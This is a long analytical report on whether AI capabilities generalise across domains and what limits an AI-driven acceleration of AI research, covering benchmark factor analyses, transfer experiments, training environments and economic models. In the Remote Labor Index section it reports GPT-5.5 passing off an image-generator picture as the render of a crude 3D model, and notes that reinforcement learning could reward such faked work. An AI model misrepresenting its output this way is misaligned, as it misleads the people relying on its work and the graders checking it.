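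Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. In September 2024, developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering, and this training improved some abilities much more than others. But four models are far too few to establish a change, as Krakauer acknowledges. If four models were tested on four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variation on average.

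### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even if they never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. The slope α (alpha) is large if a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, so that models go quickly from failing most of them to solving most of them. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one two units above scores 88%.

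This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a middle one scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and a new one scores 88% on the hard benchmark. If both slopes are 1, the middle model is two units above the old one and the new model is two units above the middle one, so the new model is four units above the old one.

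Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The fitting process adjusts every C, D and α to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, because the equation fits the data equally well if the whole scale is shifted or stretched. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that the public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the scale is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI also publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering.

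A rising index can't show that abilities rise together, because the equation gives each model only one capability number. If a new model were much better at mathematics and no better at anything else, its index would still be higher. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model, and say they chose it for simplicity.

Differences between real and predicted scores are more informative. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the equation explains about 71% of the variation on average, so one number accounts for most of it. But the errors differ by developer. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and several fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Google DeepMind's Gemini models beat their predicted scores on GeoBench. These differences suggest that developers can push one ability ahead of the others.

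The single scale works less well once people are included. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, so no single difficulty applies to both. It tries a version with four abilities instead.

### How unrelated skills can rise together

Even a very strong common factor does not prove that training in one domain improves another. Suppose that each time a developer doubles its number of practice problems in chemistry or law, its model's score in that subject rises by 10 percentage points and its score in the other doesn't change. If the developer buys more problems in both subjects, both scores will rise together, even though training in one subject doesn't help with the other. If a rival company buys many more chemistry problems but no more law problems, its model will improve only in chemistry.

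| Model | Chemistry problems | Law problems | Chemistry score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 25% |
| 2024 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 40% | 35% |
| 2025 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 2026 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 60% | 55% |
| 2026, rival company | 8,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 25% |

For the first four models, the two scores are perfectly correlated, so the first principal component explains 100% of the variation. But skill in one subject doesn't transfer to the other. Both scores rise because the developer spends more on both subjects every year. Including the rival's model lowers the correlation to 0.47, but the first component still explains 74% of the variation. Seeing that the skills are separate requires comparing the two models from 2026, which have the same chemistry score but very different law scores.

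Real models have this problem too, because compute and training data have grown at the same time as nearly every score. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models trained in the same way, the first component rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. This could be because compute increases a general ability, or because a larger model trained on more text learns more chemistry, law and programming without any of them helping the others. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping web text and that developers optimise for well-known benchmarks, both of which would make scores rise together.

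In Epoch AI's benchmark data, the median correlation between two benchmarks, based on how they rank the models, is 0.73. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, because the later ones are better at everything. Benchmarks with results from a similar period, such as 2019 to 2025, will therefore correlate strongly, so the small gap may not mean that categories hardly matter. Comparing models released in the same few months is a better test, but there are few of them and the results are noisier.

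Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual ability that no developer has trained for and checking whether it rises with the others. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure an ability wasn't trained for. Controlled experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in another avoid this problem.

If the common factor mostly reflects shared spending, AI can still improve at almost everything for as long as developers keep paying. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to improving AI this way. But if shared spending explained the common factor entirely, developers would have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, so broad progress would slow down if investment did.

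### Uneven progress across domains

METR estimates an AI's time horizon by giving it tasks of many lengths and finding where a curve fitted to its success rate crosses 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied a version of this method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, science questions and competition mathematics. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter, which put these skills about two years behind.

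Most of the horizons were growing quickly, including those for computer use. In competition mathematics they doubled about every three months. The exception was Tesla's driving software, whose horizon took about 20 months to double. METR found no domain where progress had clearly fallen below an exponential rate. That is consistent with a general ability improving across domains, but also with heavy investment in every domain that has a popular benchmark. METR warns that benchmarks tend to cover things AI is already fairly good at. They measure almost none of the main skills of managers and nurses, for example.

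The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 freelance projects worth a combined $144,000. They include 3D models, architectural drawings, animation, audio and data analysis. People compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where they judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

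In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects. Some of the earlier rise came from better tools around the models. For example, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticises the first agent's work until the work is good enough or the budget runs out.

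These scores look low beside the results in mathematics. OpenAI's agents proved the Navier–Stokes result in September, settling one of the field's most famous problems, but according to the Anthropic announcement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matches a freelancer on only about 21% of projects. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI spent millions of dollars on one theorem and used a model still in training, while the Center for AI Safety allowed at most $150 per project when it tested Fable 5.

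A gap like this doesn't rule out a general ability, because some tasks may need more of it than others. But if performance depended only on one general ability, work that is easy for people would probably be easy for AI too, and often it isn't. The Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, so a time horizon makes no sense for that mix of work. Models could finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, which a skilled person can do quickly.

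This may be partly because developers find it harder to train models on work that is hard to check. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the index gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce the realistic picture that was supposed to show it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software. Reinforcement learning with such a judge could reward models for faking work in this way.

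The same unevenness appears within AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR on abilities that matter for such research. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

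AI time horizons seem to be much shorter on real research work than on METR's tests. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a time horizon of a few hours at most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares real work with METR's tests using the 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the horizons that OpenAI's and Google's models would have on METR's tests. These estimates are 33 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

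Differences between the two kinds of task could explain much of this gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while real research depends on knowledge of the project, and some tasks researchers hand over may be impossible for anyone. But an AI that does AI research has to work under those conditions, so its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index could greatly overstate how much of that work it can do.

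## Whether training in one domain improves others

Researchers can test whether learning one skill improves another by starting with two copies of the same model, training one in a single domain, and testing both in other domains. If the trained copy does better there, its training transferred. Benchmark scores that rise together aren't enough to show whether this happened.

A copy given no further training is an imperfect control. Models that have only been pretrained often fail tests because they don't state their answers in a form the scoring program can read. Almost any further training on questions with answers corrects this, so scores can rise in every subject even if the model has learned nothing about most of them. Training the second copy for the same length of time on something unrelated would show how much of the gain comes from better formatting. If an experiment lacks such a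 control, a very low starting score is a reason for caution about its results.

### Training on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains into other domains. The training method seemed to matter more than the model's size. To check this, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, on only mathematics problems, about 47,000 of them.

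The team trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked answers, keeping only those that reached the correct result. They trained another copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. Each score in the table is an average over four tests.

| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
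| Imitation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0%.)

Both methods seem to have improved other kinds of reasoning, mostly on one test of planning. The model's score on that test rose from 10.7% before training to over 65% after either method, probably in part because the model learned how to state an answer. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 36.6% to 46.2%, while imitation raised it only to 37.5%. On programming, the one of those three that matters most for AI research, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, and imitation lowered it to 21.9%.

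Imitation seems to do harm because it changes how the model writes about everything. When the team asked for a resignation email, the imitation-trained model kept producing words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in long mathematical reasoning. The team counted 158 tokens in its response that the original model ranked differently, compared with 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation.

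*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) suggests how much of a gain can come from formatting. After reinforcement learning on finding mathematical counterexamples, a model's score rose from 13% to 65% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only from 83% to 88% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The original model already gave its GSM8K answers in the right form, so the five-point gain there is better evidence of improved reasoning than the 52-point gain on MATH-500. Training by imitation alone left the GSM8K score at 82%.

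### Science, logic and puzzles

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained separate copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in four domains, using reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems in each. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives each copy's gains in percentage points.

| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
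|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training improved mathematics, but only training on puzzles improved puzzle-solving much. Logic training raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did, though it seems unlikely that logic problems about who is lying taught the model algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning of any kind brought out this ability. Lambert had argued in Interconnects that current reinforcement learning mainly suits domains that models have seen in pretraining. If so, the gain is real but hard to repeat, because a model has a limited amount of unused ability to bring out.

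The 9-point gain on GPQA, the science test, is almost no evidence that training on mathematics improved the model's knowledge of science. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, which means it often failed to give a usable answer. After the training it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing.

Training in one domain can also damage another. In a second experiment, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test, and further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%. A model trained on mathematics first and science second did well at both, scoring 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. The logic score was 87.3% after training on logic, then mathematics, then science, but 63.8% after training in the reverse order. When Yang and colleagues mixed all three domains together, the model scored 95.4% on logic,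 compared with 88.1% after training on logic alone. Mixing seems to prevent most of the harm, but developers need training problems in every domain they care about.

### Agent tasks

Much of AI research consists of long series of actions, such as running code, reading the results and trying again, which exam questions test poorly. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to act in one of five simulated environments and then tested them in all five. The environments included an online shop, a household and a crafting game.

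Reinforcement learning raised the score of the larger model, which has 7 billion weights, by an average of 41 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. The small average combines large gains and large losses. Training the model to answer questions with a search engine raised its shopping score by 18 points and lowered its household score by 10. Training it in a simple grid world cut its shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%.

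Transfer from easy tasks to hard ones was much stronger. When the same model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard shopping tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. It had apparently learned how to use that shop, which helped with any task there but with little elsewhere.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found a less favourable pattern with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. As reinforcement learning went on, the model's scores rose in the training environment and fell in unfamiliar ones. Similar subject matter did little to prevent this. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than training in a simulated household, although the household and laboratory tasks were much alike. The model generalised best from environments where it had to sort through a lot of information and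 make long plans. Adding irrelevant details to what the model saw also improved transfer, as did having it reason step by step during training. Developers may therefore be able to get more transfer from the same number of domains by designing the environments differently.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on real software problems, in which agents edited files and ran commands until the code passed its tests. This training also improved the model on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning limited to code and search did not improve scores on three benchmarks of tool use, while training on varied artificial agent tasks improved them substantially. The results are compatible because the two companies tested different skills. DeepSeek's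 comparison is also loosely controlled, because it used different versions of the model rather than two copies of the same one.

### Code in pretraining

Developers can also vary the amount of code in a model's pretraining data. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights with and without code. Including code raised scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2% on general knowledge, both in relative terms. The same year, Jackson Petty and colleagues found that a larger share of code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks that need structured output, but could worsen it on tests of grammar and world knowledge.

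Training on code seems to improve reasoning, at least in small models, but the effect is modest. In the Cohere experiment, adding code raised programming performance about twelvefold but reasoning performance by only 8%.

### Buying environments one domain at a time

Laboratories pay for training environments skill by skill. If transfer were very strong, they could train their models in a few domains and the models would become good at the others too. An environment has a setting in which the model can act, a set of tasks and an automatic check of the results. For programming, a supplier can take existing software that lacks a feature, ask the model to add it and run tests to check whether it works. A thousand agents can attempt the task at once, each with its own copy of the software.

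Other domains are harder to simulate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the pretraining experiment with Han, points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a thousand agents can't practise buying things on Amazon, because Amazon would block them. Suppliers therefore build imitations of shops, email programs and chat services, which takes a lot of human labour. Patel expects this to get much easier once AI can build the imitations itself. But he sees no way to do the same for winning a court case or an election, where each attempt takes months and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed.

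AI labs have relied heavily on this kind of training. According to SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argued that laboratories' spending on training environments suggested they expected models to keep generalising poorly. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use. If models would soon learn on the job as people do, he reasoned, there would be no point in training them in advance to use browsers and build financial models in Excel. He also argued that AI as capable as people was not close unless models would soon learn this way.

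Patel considered the reply that laboratories only need to build an AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn better. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's basic learning abilities would solve a problem that researchers had failed to solve for most of a century. He added that the laboratories didn't seem to be pursuing that plan anyway, because they were teaching models skills that automating a top AI researcher doesn't require, such as making PowerPoint slides.

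The purchases are weaker evidence against transfer than Patel suggested. Even if transfer is strong, a company should buy an environment whenever the extra skill is worth more than the environment costs. Suppose training in other domains would bring a model to 50% on spreadsheet tasks, and a $1 million spreadsheet environment would bring it to 80%. A company with millions of paying customers would buy the environment. Patel agreed that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once, so that each copy doesn't have to learn them separately, but he thought most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. The purchases do show that transfer is far from complete, since a company wouldn't pay for an improvement it would get anyway.

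### Generality from wide coverage

Buying many narrow environments could also be how laboratories make models general. Pretraining on text about nearly everything produced models that outperformed specialised language systems, and Patel says the laboratories are betting that reinforcement learning will work similarly. A model trained on millions of tasks in thousands of varied environments might learn skills the tasks share, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress for weeks on a vague assignment.

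Some experiments give this view modest support. The varied tasks in DeepSeek's experiment helped where code and search alone did not. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes models with 8 and 14 billion weights that trained mainly on artificial tool-use tasks and also improved at mathematics and search. The training included 4,000 mathematics and search examples, however, so this was not a pure test of transfer. The paper also reports that training on an existing dataset with few kinds of tool did not significantly improve performance on agent tasks. But for the comparison with pretraining to hold, gains in unfamiliar domains would have to keep growing as the number of environments rises from a handful to thousands, and none of these experiments measured that.

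Covering many domains also takes more compute with reinforcement learning than with pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token it predicts. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that in reinforcement learning, a model may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens to receive one bit of information about whether its answer was right.

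Beren Millidge, who had argued that most algorithmic progress is data progress, thinks it is partly an advantage that reinforcement learning gives a model so little information. He discussed this with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the researcher Charlie O'Neill in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to a Chinese-language account of the conversation, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said that imitation makes a model match every token of an example, including the many that don't matter, whereas reinforcement learning passes on only whether the answer was right. O'Neill said that reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so it preserves general skills but adds little new knowledge. If he is right, training in thousands of environments could teach a model good working habits that apply almost anywhere, but it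 would still have to learn the facts of an unfamiliar field some other way.

Patel called the bet an open empirical question. He doubted it partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that a model trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones. Patel reasoned that if skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, they are unlikely to carry over from office work to building a company. Xi and colleagues found strong transfer from easy to hard tasks, which is some evidence against this, but their agents trained on tasks of at most 30 steps.

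### What is left of Patel's argument

In November 2026, Patel changed his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). His reason was not that models had started to generalise like people. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't do his video editor's job.

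He still believes the first part of his earlier argument, that models generalise poorly and laboratories have to make up for it with narrow training. But he no longer thinks it follows that AI couldn't soon automate AI research. That inference assumed that a system needs a human's ability to learn before it can make major discoveries, and OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem without it. The proof doesn't refute the assumption for fields other than mathematics, including AI research, but "super implausible" is now much too strong.

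### Transfer into AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI to get better at AI research, but it doesn't require training in one domain to improve all the others. The results of AI research can then improve AI elsewhere. Patel's example is the transformer, which researchers designed for translation but which turned out to work for text in general and for images. Similarly, developers first worked out how to train reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. An AI that could only do AI research could still invent a training method that makes its successors better at editing video.

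Improvements carry over between domains best when they don't depend on knowledge of a particular domain. Patel argues that most improvements in pretraining data meet this condition, because machine-learning researchers with no other expertise made them. But his experiment with Han covered only pretraining. In his December 2025 essay, he quoted Millidge's view that much of the progress on benchmarks came from billions of dollars paid to doctors, people with PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers. An AI researcher could not easily replace a doctor's knowledge of what a good answer looks like. If post-training continues to depend on such experts, AI could improve very quickly at research, mathematics and programming, but in medicine and law only as fast as people produce training material. The research loop could still accelerate, though some fields would benefit later.

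Laboratories can also train models directly on AI research, at least where a computer can check the result. For example, they can ask a model to make a training run faster and measure the time. The most important question is whether training on these checkable tasks also makes models better at the rest of the work, such as choosing which question to study. Patel thinks the uncheckable part is small, because researchers can measure how well a model predicts new text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answered, objected that defining a measure that models can't game is most of the work. O'Neill similarly distinguished optimising towards a clear goal from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example of open-ended science was the decision to train a model to predict large amounts of text when DeepMind was trying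 to reach intelligence through games.

Several of the failures matter less under this narrower requirement. An AI researcher doesn't need to shop online or tidy a simulated house, so weak transfer to those tasks is no obstacle. Huan and colleagues' finding that mathematics training improved programming is more relevant, as are the broad gains from Xiaomi's coding agents. Both suggest that training on checkable problems improves some other skills that research needs, though those skills were also easy to check.

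The evidence on harder-to-check skills is less encouraging. In METR's tests of research abilities, models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. These tests did not measure transfer, and the models' judgment may have improved along with their coding from a lower starting point. A direct test would train one of two copies of a model on machine-learning tasks with measurable results, then have both copies choose which experiments to run next and compare what those experiments achieve. If judgment improved by only a few points while coding improved by forty, as in Xi and colleagues' environments, developers would need a separate way to train judgment.

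## What limits the research gained from more capable AI

If AI improves much more at coding than at judgment, it speeds up only part of a researcher's work, and the rest limits the overall speedup. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days of the work 100 times faster but doesn't change the other 10. The project now takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster, and the unchanged work takes up 92% of that time. Making the AI's part another ten times faster would save less than a day. If AI instead took over half of the remaining human work, with the same 100-fold speedup, the project would take just under 6 days.

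The example assumes that every project needs its full 10 days of human work. In practice, researchers can often do more of whatever has become easier, such as running twenty quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.6 means that when the price of one input falls 1% relative to another, people use about 0.6% more of it relative to the other. The example has an elasticity of zero. At 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's model of AI automation, the same improvement would make research about 35 times faster. As long as some tasks need people, though, the speedup has a limit. Even infinitely fast AI would make research only 10 times faster at an elasticity of zero, and about 370 times faster at 0.61.

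The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that how much AI can accelerate any field depends largely on the same three quantities: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

### Capability and efficiency

The basic growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

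His model splits research into tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute yields on those tasks. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed.

If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, and progress is held up by the tasks people still do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Progress then slows as the problems get harder. An explosion needs both kinds of progress because neither can make up for a lack of the other. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, similar to r, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion.

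Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and that research labour at leading laboratories has doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about 2.8 doublings a year. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software, which leaves about 1.3 doublings a year if compute stops growing. He estimates from the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people.

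The most research that people and unlimited AI labour could do together rises steeply as the human share shrinks. At an elasticity of 0.61, halving the human share raises this ceiling almost sixfold. Tadepalli's figures imply that the ceiling doubles about 4.3 times a year, while research labour doubles 1.24 times. The capability return is the ratio of these two rates, which he estimates at 3.45 before rounding.

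He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range meant to cover the published evidence:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both returns | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth where it grows fastest.

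His efficiency estimate combines four very different figures. The highest is 3.2-fold growth a year, based on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The lowest is about 9% a year, and counts only the scale-independent gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Used alone, the highest figure would give an efficiency return of 1.36, and the lowest about 0.1. The result could therefore depend on how much past progress relied on growing compute, which is still unsettled.

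The estimate of the capability return looks more reliable, but it assumes that length is what makes a task hard for AI. The Center for AI Safety found no link between length and difficulty for AI in freelance work. If the remaining human tasks are short but need good judgment, a longer time horizon won't automate them, and the estimate of 3.45 is too high. AI also has a much shorter horizon on real research than on METR's tests, but this matters less because the calculation uses only the horizon's growth rate.

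The model also leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes chips are used only to run AI researchers, so compute for experiments and training can never run short. It treats an AI that becomes better than any human at choosing research directions as merely more efficient at that task. It also assumes some tasks will always need people, so it can't describe what happens if AI takes over every task.

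### Agents given unpublished research questions

Researchers can test how well AI handles the hard-to-check parts of research by giving it a whole research question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents worked on the questions without seeing the papers, and the papers' authors graded the results as conference submissions.

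One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables changes in character. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for chips and full access to the web. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

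The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents responded poorly when those ideas didn't work. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, although 110 hours remained before its original deadline. It decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

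The agents could have another AI review their drafts, but its feedback didn't help much. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

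Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases could lead reviewers to reject a borderline paper, but scores of 1 and 2 are not borderline, and the AI reviewer found many of the same faults.

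A better model or better software around it might still have done well. The team repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. That agent found more realistic data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. The team could not test the stronger Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a similar test that includes Fable 5, in which scientists judge three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which model wrote which.

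If models can recognise poor research before they can avoid producing it, developers could improve the agents by using AI reviews as a reward in reinforcement learning. But Kirgis and colleagues had only bad papers to review, so they couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer would have accepted a good one.

They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development needs open-ended research rather than steady improvement on measurable targets. If open-ended research is a tenth of the work and AI can't do it, research speeds up about ninefold in the simple example. That would be a dramatic but one-time increase, and further progress on the other nine tenths would add little.

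### Compute for experiments

Even an AI with excellent judgment has to test its ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers and compute for training. Tadepalli's model covers human labour and the compute for running AI researchers. Compute for experiments could be a separate bottleneck, because a software intelligence explosion would multiply the researchers without adding chips for their experiments.

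More research labour might still make up for a shortage of experiments. For example, a team with plenty of time to think can choose its experiments better and design them to use less compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace research compute by estimating the elasticity of substitution between the two.

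The threshold for the elasticity is again 1. Above it, more labour keeps raising research output even if compute is fixed, and an explosion depends on how λ compares with β, as before. Below it, fixed compute caps research output, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

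One estimate of how easily compute and researchers can replace each other uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests one can easily replace the other. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose about sixfold each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

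The second version of the estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. If an idea has to be tested on a model almost as large as the best ones, the test becomes more expensive as the best models grow, even while compute gets cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms wouldn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they stretch the compute for research and the compute for the largest model by the same factor.

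Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They call the results of this check qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

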